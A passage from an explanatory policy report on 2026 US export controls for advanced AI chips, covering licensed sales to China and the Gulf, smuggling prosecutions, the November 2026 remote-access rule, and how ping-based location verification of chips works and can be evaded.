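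Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, saw the numbers as a sign of restraint because BIS had approved only about one in four of the chips requested. That ratio depends on how many chips the companies chose to request. The approved chips total about 15.5 billion TPP, nearly 20 times what the AI diffusion rule would have let a country like India or Switzerland import over three years under its national ceiling. Alibaba's 75,000 H200s alone would have exceeded that ceiling.

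Another way to judge the number is by what the chips could train. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at full speed, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. If all 579,868 worked together, they would perform

579,868 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second,

and would finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, in about five days. No Chinese company was going to have all the chips, and keeping half a million of them busy on one model would be very difficult. But Alibaba could have completed the same run with its 75,000 in about 39 days.

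### Buyers with alleged military ties

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) drew attention to approvals for "Chinese Military Companies like Alibaba and Tencent". The phrase refers to the Defense Department's list of companies it believes work with China's armed forces. The 2026 list also includes Baidu and BYD. The four companies account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this cast doubt on whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

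The approvals did not necessarily break the January rule. The Defense Department's list mainly restricts the department's own contracting, while BIS uses a separate definition of "military end user" set out in the export regulations. The department added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited by Inquisitr. Tencent, however, had been on the list since January 2025, so BIS approved 150,000 chips for a company that the Defense Department had already publicly linked to the Chinese military.

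The committee also said that Nvidia had proposed to sell through "possible chip-smuggling fronts". Its documents named Maginfra, New Matrix and Aivres, which appeared in several applications. The New York Times had found empty offices at the first two, and links to companies under national-security sanctions. Yet Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, did not say that BIS had approved sales involving these firms, only what it would mean "if" it had.

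BIS responded that several agencies take part in licensing decisions and that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. The Commerce Department added that the January rule had imposed significant new security requirements on applicants. Nvidia said the approvals, which followed a review of more than half a year, were limited in volume and subject to strict conditions.

### Why approval did not mean delivery

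The BIS tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark all the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which was 2% of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion. Those sales would amount to about 80,000 H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

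The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which could block chips that the United States had licensed for export and did not want companies to become more dependent on American technology. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), published the day BIS posted the January rule, noted that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had already spoken of China "rejecting" the H200. Chinese internet companies wanted the chips, but each H200 they bought was a lost sale for a Chinese chipmaker, and the US government had shown with the H20 that it could cut off supplies without notice.

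By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people quoted by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Hong Kong has its own customs system, so goods can wait there without entering the mainland. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips. A company with 10,000 H200s would need almost ten months to complete the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run that Alibaba's full allocation could complete in 39 days.

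The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with the others. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Nvidia would have needed licences to send the chips there. BIS had apparently approved slightly fewer than 600,000 Nvidia chips by May, though it may have approved more afterwards. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales would also account for only a fraction of such a stockpile, unless the company had recorded the sales in an earlier quarter or had yet to record them. Until someone publishes shipping records, the Hong Kong figure is best taken as a sign of how firmly Beijing was holding back imports.

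On 17 November, two days before the committee released the licence records, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress, who took over after Huang resigned the previous week, didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, said "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market. Either Beijing's restrictions or the political pressure in Washington, where senators were preparing to question Huang about chip smuggling, would have been a sufficient commercial reason to stop.

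The administration had not publicly asked for the halt and saw no need to make it binding. After the records came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on Nvidia's exports to China were necessary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November. The January rule gives Nvidia a way to resume sales if it chooses to and Beijing lets the chips in.

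## What were the Gulf states allowed to buy?

BIS kept Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China but let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy them. Both governments want to host some of the world's largest AI data centres, and each has a state-backed company to build them. Saudi Arabia's is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The UAE's is G42, based in Abu Dhabi, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

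### The May 2025 agreements

Trump toured the Gulf in the week his administration announced the end of the AI diffusion rule. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025), based on two unnamed sources, described a draft agreement that would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get 100,000 of them, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest for their own data centres in the country. Reuters put G42's share alone at three or four times the compute that the diffusion rule would have allowed the Emirates.

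If all 500,000 were B200s, one year's imports would total 18 billion TPP, more than all the chips BIS had approved for China by May 2026. But the 500,000 figure comes from anonymous sources. The published summary of the agreement, the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is a few short paragraphs long and gives no quantity of chips.

The two presidents also announced plans for a 10-square-mile campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would draw 5 gigawatts. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Nvidia and other American companies. A gigawatt can power about 500,000 chips, according to *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. At that rate, the full campus could power about 2.5 million chips, which would take five years to import at the draft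 ceiling.

Saudi Arabia announced large chip purchases during the same tour but did not sign its own AI partnership with Washington until November 2025, according to the think tank AGSI.

### What BIS licensed and what arrived

The chips were slow to arrive. Both countries still needed licences under the 2023 rules, and American officials worried that China would get access to the chips. They also debated whether to sell directly to a company run by Sheikh Tahnoon, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Middle East Eye. In October 2025, BIS issued its first licences for the Emirates under the agreement, but none covered chips for G42, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

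On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed the two national companies, G42 and Humain, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The GB300 is a later, faster Blackwell product than the B200. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 GB300s would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, which is 2% of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. Even so, at 40% of their advertised 16-bit speed, they could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month.

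Humain announced on the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, 17 times as many as its licence covered.

| Buyer | Announced or reported plan | Licensed in November 2025 | Delivered, so far as is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 chips a year | up to 35,000 | a "first batch" by May 2026, number unpublished |
| Humain | 600,000 over three years | up to 35,000 | some Blackwell chips in December 2025, number unpublished |
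| American companies in the Emirates | 400,000 a year | not covered by this approval | unpublished |

Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, announced the first delivery in May 2026, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). G42 had received nothing more by July, according to Just Security.

Humain has since added data centre systems with AMD's MI355X chip, which were running in Saudi Arabia by August 2026 (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). In October, Humain and Nvidia announced plans to deploy about 27,000 more chips in phases from the end of the year (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, 2026). The plan covers 84 megawatts, including 50 for an American customer that Humain did not name (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal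 with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

### Licence-free chips for the Emirates

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for the most important Emirati buyers. The rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets these organisations receive advanced AI chips in the country without one:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but excluding state-owned corporations
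- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The rule doesn't limit how many chips they may import. Other companies in the Emirates still need a licence. They can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. BIS also said it would "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs.

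The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. BIS did not define the phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, its efforts against diversion, and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. No other Middle Eastern state has the same status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), so Humain still needs licences.

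### What the buyers promised

Under the clearest condition, the Emirates agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). Neither government has published a deadline, a list of the data centres that count, or a penalty for falling short. The Emirates also pledged in March 2025, two months before the AI agreement, to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. By that October they had not divided the pledge into specific projects. It is hard to say how much of the money depends on chips.

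A second promise was that American companies would run the data centres. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) reserved the campus's compute for American hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and for other approved cloud providers. The two governments would also work together to check customers' identities. This arrangement barely addresses G42's own chips, which the company can now import without a licence.

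The security terms are the least public. The Commerce Department made the November 2025 licences conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but didn't say what they were. The Middle East Institute, which supported the sales, asked the department to publish them so that companies would know what to build. Outsiders can't tell whether the requirements are as strict as the diffusion rule's published standards for trusted operators.

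G42 offered some safeguards in February 2026. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the company would use cryptographic tracking, verify end users, and let American officials see whether anyone was misusing its clusters. He called it a voluntary pilot, and G42 described the framework as something it intended to develop (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

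Just Security argues that the July rule freed G42 from the security conditions attached to its earlier licences. The rule contains no replacement for them. It requires every end user of the chips to be on the approved list, and general bans on dangerous uses and users remain in force. But the rule doesn't specify whether a customer who rents the chips over the internet counts as an end user.

### The case for selling

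Supporters of the sales assume that the Gulf states will build data centres whether or not the technology is American. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* argues that the deals can put American chips and cloud services where Chinese ones might otherwise go, and could give Washington influence over how the region governs AI. Huawei already runs a cloud region in Saudi Arabia. The paper also warns that without continued American leverage the projects could become "technically American, but strategically unaligned". The July rule reduced that leverage, because BIS no longer has to approve each large order.

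Energy is another attraction. American developers struggle to get power for new data centres, whereas the Emirates have gas, solar and nuclear plants and a government that can push projects through quickly. But the advantage was already modest before the war with Iran. A model by two Just Security contributors put the average time to connect a 100-megawatt data centre at 22 months in the Emirates and two years in the United States. The Emirates' power supply is also limited, and the full Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to as much as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

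Gulf capital also helps American companies pay for AI development. The Emirates are investing in Anthropic and xAI, according to the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* (2026). *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that in November 2026 funds in the region were discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20–30 billion.

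Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals for China, said the July rule would worsen the chip shortage and slow American AI development, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). BIS said the rule would not compromise construction in the United States, and the matching investments are supposed to ensure this. Those investments can pay for buildings and power, but they don't relieve the shortage, because chips sent to Abu Dhabi are still unavailable to data centres in the United States.

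### The case against

Most critics have focused on China. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called the November 2025 licences "an extraordinary national security mistake" because of the buyers' ties to Beijing (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Trump Administration’s Decision to Authorize AI-Chip Exports to Saudi Arabia and UAE*, 2025). In the Gulf, remote access may be a larger risk than diversion of the chips to China, since a Chinese company could rent a cluster in Abu Dhabi. McGuire called the Emirates a potential "back door for China" for this reason.

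Helberg replied that the Emirati government had acted when Washington raised concerns about particular dealings with China. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country. But an inspector can't tell who is using the chips by counting them. Identifying the users depends on customer checks, whose details are mostly private. BIS's rule on remote access came in November 2026, after these criticisms.

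Theft of model weights is a related worry, because an American developer has to keep a copy of its model in Abu Dhabi to serve customers from there. Just Security argues that the July rule left the US government with less visibility and legal authority to protect such copies. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, rejected some of the commentary on the rule as "inaccurate" and argued that the change would strengthen AI security. American operators have strong commercial reasons to guard their own models, but they had the same reasons before July, when the government still thought it necessary to impose conditions.

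The sales could also give the Emirates more bargaining power. If American developers come to rely on Gulf data centres and Gulf investors, the Emirati government will be able to ask for favours, and those developers will have a reason to support it in Washington. Al Otaiba responded that his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. This is partly true, because the Emirates need a steady supply of new American chips to keep their data centres competitive, and Washington could cut it off. But MGX has also invested in a data centre near Paris for the French developer Mistral, which Just Security interprets as an attempt to keep other options open.

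Compute in the Gulf may be harder for the United States to regulate. If Congress one day required safety tests before large training runs, it could apply the law to Microsoft or OpenAI wherever they trained, but applying it to G42 would be harder. American ownership would help, and this may be the best argument for making G42 become a US company. But it would not help with the Emirati armed forces, which can also import chips without a licence.

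These objections were mostly about China, leverage and the chip shortage, and rarely about loss of human control over AI. Safety advocates who supported chip controls to keep the United States ahead of China had a less obvious case for applying them to the Gulf, because the Emirates are an American partner. Anthropic had suggested conditions for larger sales to such countries, but it is unclear whether the Emirati deal met them because the two governments have kept its security terms private.

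### The Trump family's business with Emirati investors

The families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, founded the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial. It issues USD1, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar). MGX used USD1 to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

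A stablecoin's issuer keeps the dollars customers pay for it and can earn interest on them. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee cited Bloomberg's calculation that a 4% return on the money would yield $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family. Separately, Just Security reported that Sheikh Tahnoon bought a stake in World Liberty for about half a billion dollars before the Commerce Department approved G42's chips in November 2025.

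After the July rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to testify about it. The White House has denied any conflict of interest and says Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. World Liberty has denied that Sheikh Tahnoon's investment was connected to chips.

No public evidence shows that anyone traded money for licences. The order of events fits the critics' suspicion, but G42 waited six months for a licence that covered about a third of the chips it had hoped to get each year. The Emirates' support in the war also gave Washington another reason to reward them. Those facts explain less well why BIS singled out MGX for favourable treatment in a rule about a whole country.

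### Data centres in a war zone

The war with Iran made the physical safety of Gulf data centres a practical problem. *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (Essaid, 2026) reports that drone strikes in March 2026 damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain and disrupted services across the region. Amazon's servers there were still offline in July, when Iranian missiles hit its sites in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened Stargate UAE in a video.

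The blockade of the Strait of Hormuz delayed deliveries of hardware, according to DW. Just Security's contributors estimated how the war could affect the returns on a new data centre. If it caused a six-month delay, raised construction costs other than computing equipment by 10%, and added a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment, building in the Emirates would probably earn less than building in the United States.

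In September the UAE was planning to replace the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to a Reuters report summarised in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). One missile could then destroy less, but guards and inspectors would have more sites to cover.

Work on the original site continued anyway. By early December, G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had finished two buildings there and was preparing to bring them into service, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. They will provide 200 of the 500 megawatts that the Emirati embassy had said would come online in 2026.

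## How do restricted chips reach Chinese developers without a licence?

Chinese developers can use restricted chips without a licence mainly by buying chips smuggled into China through other countries or by renting chips that stay abroad. Smuggling has broken American export law since the controls began in 2022. Renting was generally legal until BIS restricted it in November 2026.

### Diversion through third countries

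In the cases American prosecutors have brought, a company outside China typically orders servers containing restricted chips and tells the seller that they are for its own use or for a customer in a permitted country. The servers then go to China, sometimes through several more firms. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server manufacturers, so it may be several sales away from the final buyer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, blamed a "very complicated" supply chain when senators questioned him about smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

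There is no official count of smuggled chips. The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips entered China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That median is about a sixth of the number BIS had approved for China by May 2026.

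The range is wide because Grunewald and Fist had to rely on indirect evidence such as press investigations. Such evidence can overstate smuggling, since resellers may exaggerate their stock and several may advertise the same chips, but it also misses the most careful smugglers, whom journalists never discover.

In July 2025 the Financial Times, drawing on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server, that would be about 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year at that rate, which is within the CNAS range. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled parts makes little sense because the company supports only authorised products. The lack of support probably makes smuggled chips less useful, but buyers apparently still bought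 them.

Court cases give firmer numbers for a much smaller part of the trade. The chip counts below for Texas and New York are rough conversions from dollar values, assuming $30,000 for a chip alone and $50,000 for a chip plus its share of the server's cost.

| Federal case | What prosecutors described | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; later shipments of H100 computers and 50 H200s stopped | 400 exported |
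| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly exported | 5,000 |
| New York, March 2026 | At least $510 million of servers sent to China in a few weeks of 2025 | 10,000 |

In the Texas case, the company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty. Prosecutors announced the case on 8 December 2025, the day Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The defendants in the New York case include a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro, though the company itself was not charged. Prosecutors allege that the defendants' Southeast Asian customer bought $2.5 billion of servers in total.

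Together, the three cases cover about 15,000 chips, roughly a tenth of CNAS's median estimate for 2024 alone. Either the estimate is too high or prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade. The New York allegations make the second explanation more plausible, because they describe one network moving thousands of chips in a few weeks.

### The dispute over Megaspeed

The largest disputed case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that split off from a Chinese video-game business in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. By November 2026, reports put its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and suggested some of the chips might have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At $50,000 each, $12 billion would buy 240,000 chips, well above the CNAS median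 estimate for all chips smuggled in 2024.

Megaspeed, a cloud company, may have broken no law if it kept its chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, so its large purchases are not evidence of smuggling. Investigators need to establish where the chips are and who owned the company when it bought them, because it would have needed a licence if it was Chinese-owned.

Nvidia is investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates smuggled chips. It has found no proof that they did, although Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating and, unlike Nvidia, can compel people to hand over records.

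Nvidia also has a conflict of interest in its own inquiry. Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who reportedly helped arrange the deals. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) says that American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang told senators that he did not believe she was a spy and that he had not shared sensitive company information with her.

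### Huang's change of account

In May 2025, Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, too much for anyone to carry off in a backpack.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled". According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not knowingly diverted anything.

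The 2025 denial was weak even when he made it. Three months earlier, Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The weight of a system doesn't prevent smuggling either, because smugglers can send heavy systems as freight or ship smaller servers instead.

At the hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify sales to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang testified, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). His 2025 statement could have been sincere if Nvidia had found no evidence of its own, but in that case the company knew too little about where its chips went for its assurances to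 be very reliable.

### Why renting was legal

A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia sends its data and code to a data centre there and downloads the results, which can include the weights of a finished model. In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The chips therefore counted as an export to Malaysia, even if a Chinese developer rented them.

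The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, and that the Shanghai developer INF Tech was going to use them. The seller was Aivres, one of the companies in the H200 applications that a House committee later published. The arrangement appeared to be legal, even though BIS would not have let INF Tech import the same chips.

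The Financial Times reported in the same month that two larger companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, were also training models in data centres in Southeast Asia. There is no public estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. Cloud providers know how much they supply but have had no general duty to tell BIS.

Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply restricted chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country. The AI diffusion rule replaced this with a licence requirement for exports worldwide. When BIS promised in May 2025 not to enforce the diffusion rule, exporters could no longer be sure that the older requirement still applied (CM Trade Law, 2026). BIS confirmed that it did on 31 May 2026.

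By then, Chinese AI companies may have bought Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). The BIS (2026) guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to shut down existing operations that otherwise complied, so some of those chips may still be in use.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule placed a condition on the chips in the data centre rather than redefining renting as an export.

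Under the Bureau of Industry and Security rule, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or transfer them abroad, if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so a seller can't protect itself by refusing to ask. Sellers and data centres must also investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

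The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents a significant volume to a Chinese developer, its owner or operator may need a licence. The rule still applies to chips inside a foreign-made server, according to Morrison Foerster.

A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. The Jakarta cluster, with about 83 million TPP, would be at nearly seven times the limit. At 40% of their advertised 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The threshold is therefore far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model from scratch. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a training cluster between buildings.

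Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that, those without one "face future export restrictions". New arrangements have needed a licence since 19 November.

BIS judges these applications case by case, so it could allow a Malaysian company to buy H200s and rent them to Alibaba, even though it would presumptively deny an application from Alibaba to buy the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. How much the new rule restricts renting will therefore depend on how officials use their discretion.

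### What the rule leaves open

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that an online service shows each user. BIS reasoned that they do not pose the same national security threat. But recommender systems can run on the same chips as language models, and ByteDance develops both. To check that a company is using the exemption honestly, BIS would need to know what software is running on the chips.

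Smaller rentals also remain legal. A Chinese company could use several unconnected data centres, each below the threshold. This would work poorly for training one large model, but it could work well for serving finished models to users, because separate sites can answer separate queries without coordinating.

The rule covers chips exported or transferred abroad. A data centre in Virginia that buys chips from an American supplier exports nothing, so its Chinese customers appear to fall outside the rule. BIS and the American courts can at least act against such a provider more easily than against one in Jakarta.

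The rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about whether earlier deployments serving Chinese companies were lawful, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If BIS tried to punish those companies, they could point to the advice it gave in 2009 and 2014. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

BIS threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. Its new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries it considers diversion risks should make smuggling through them harder, but smugglers can switch to countries where ordinary buyers still need no licence.

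### Can BIS enforce the controls?

According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule and directed BIS to issue it. BIS nevertheless has to enforce it, along with controls on thousands of other products.

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, up from $191 million the year before. Nvidia's revenue in its most recent quarter averaged more than $235 million every five hours. BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2025, and many of them worked on licensing or regulation rather than investigations.

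BIS has had only about a dozen export control officers overseas, who visit foreign buyers and check that goods are where they should be. When Grunewald and Fist wrote their CNAS report in 2025, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Unless chips can transmit their location, these visits are one of the few ways to confirm that a shipment has not been moved.

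BIS can reduce this work by making exporters and data centres do much of the checking, as the November rule does. This helps when companies are honest, because they usually have better records than the government. It is less useful when a buyer lies convincingly or a seller deliberately avoids finding out.

The new rule also adds to the licensing work at BIS. In August 2025, Reuters reported that the agency already had its longest backlog of licence applications in more than 30 years. BIS must now also review sales to five more countries and applications from data centres with Chinese customers, and many of these applications will arrive before the February deadline.

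## Can a chip's location be checked after it is exported?

Regulators can find out roughly where an exported chip is if it is switched on and connected to the internet. The leading method, ping-based location verification, times the chip's reply to a message from a computer in a known place. It can confirm that a chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia has not gone to China, but it can't identify who is using the chip.

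### How ping-based verification works

The method depends on a private key, a secret number stored inside each chip. Nvidia's recent AI chips already have such keys, which let a customer confirm that a chip is genuine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the exchange:

1. A trusted "landmark" server opens an encrypted connection to the chip and sends it a challenge, such as a random number.
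2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key, producing an answer that nobody without the key could give, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and records how long the reply took.
4. From that time, the server works out how far away the chip could be.

The owner can't prepare an answer in advance because the challenge is random, and only one chip has the key, so no other chip can answer. If a smuggler set up a relay in Singapore for a chip in Shenzhen, the relay would have to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signed answer, so the reply would arrive late.

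The signal has to travel there and back, so the limit on the distance is

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, the figure given in a draft from the IETF (2026), a body that sets technical standards for the internet. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip can be at most

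300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

away, or about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip isn't there. Even Hainan, the large Chinese island nearest to Singapore, is more than 1,900 km away.

A fast reply can prove that a chip is near the server, but a slow one can't prove that it is far away, because distance isn't the only cause of delay. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply through fibre, but a chip in Singapore could take just as long if the network were congested or its owner deliberately delayed the reply. Each extra millisecond, including any time the chip spends calculating its signature, adds 100 km to the distance estimated for fibre.

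Measurements from several servers narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. An engineer at the chip company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that three servers around the world would be enough to work out a position (*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the method as "relatively low precision". That is good enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but it is harder to tell which side of a border a chip is on. Hanoi is about 130 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule China out, even assuming signals travel no faster than they do in fibre.

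The distance estimate also depends on the assumed signal speed. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours, so a regulator might assume that signals cover only 100 km per millisecond. A 20-millisecond round trip would then seem to put the chip within 1,000 km. But a smuggler with a direct private fibre line could produce the same round-trip time from 2,000 km away. Assuming signals travel at the speed of light prevents this, but it enlarges the search area and requires more servers.

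### What a reply cannot show

A ping can't show who is using the chip. A chip in Malaysia would pass the test whether a local hospital or Alibaba was renting it, so the method helps against smuggling but not against remote access.

Location checks also add little for the H200s that BIS has licensed for China, because a ping can't distinguish an internet company's data centre in Beijing from a military laboratory across the city.

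Chips in a warehouse or on a ship can't reply to a location check. The method would therefore miss diversion in transit, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a guide to enforcing the controls. BIS might notice later, when a chip failed to report from its intended data centre. To do so, it would need a register of exported chips and their intended locations, and a rule on how long a chip may go without reporting before someone investigates.

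The key that identifies a chip could also be stolen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. A smuggler could then load the key onto an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer location checks quickly and correctly while the chip was used in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by the characteristics of its hardware instead, and their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. It has not yet been tested on a fleet of hundreds of thousands of chips, or against owners who are trying to defeat it.

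Stealing keys would still be laborious because each chip has its own, so a network that smuggled 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys. An easier attack might be to take control of a landmark server and falsify its measurements, so whoever ran the servers would need to guard them well.

### Inspections and declarations

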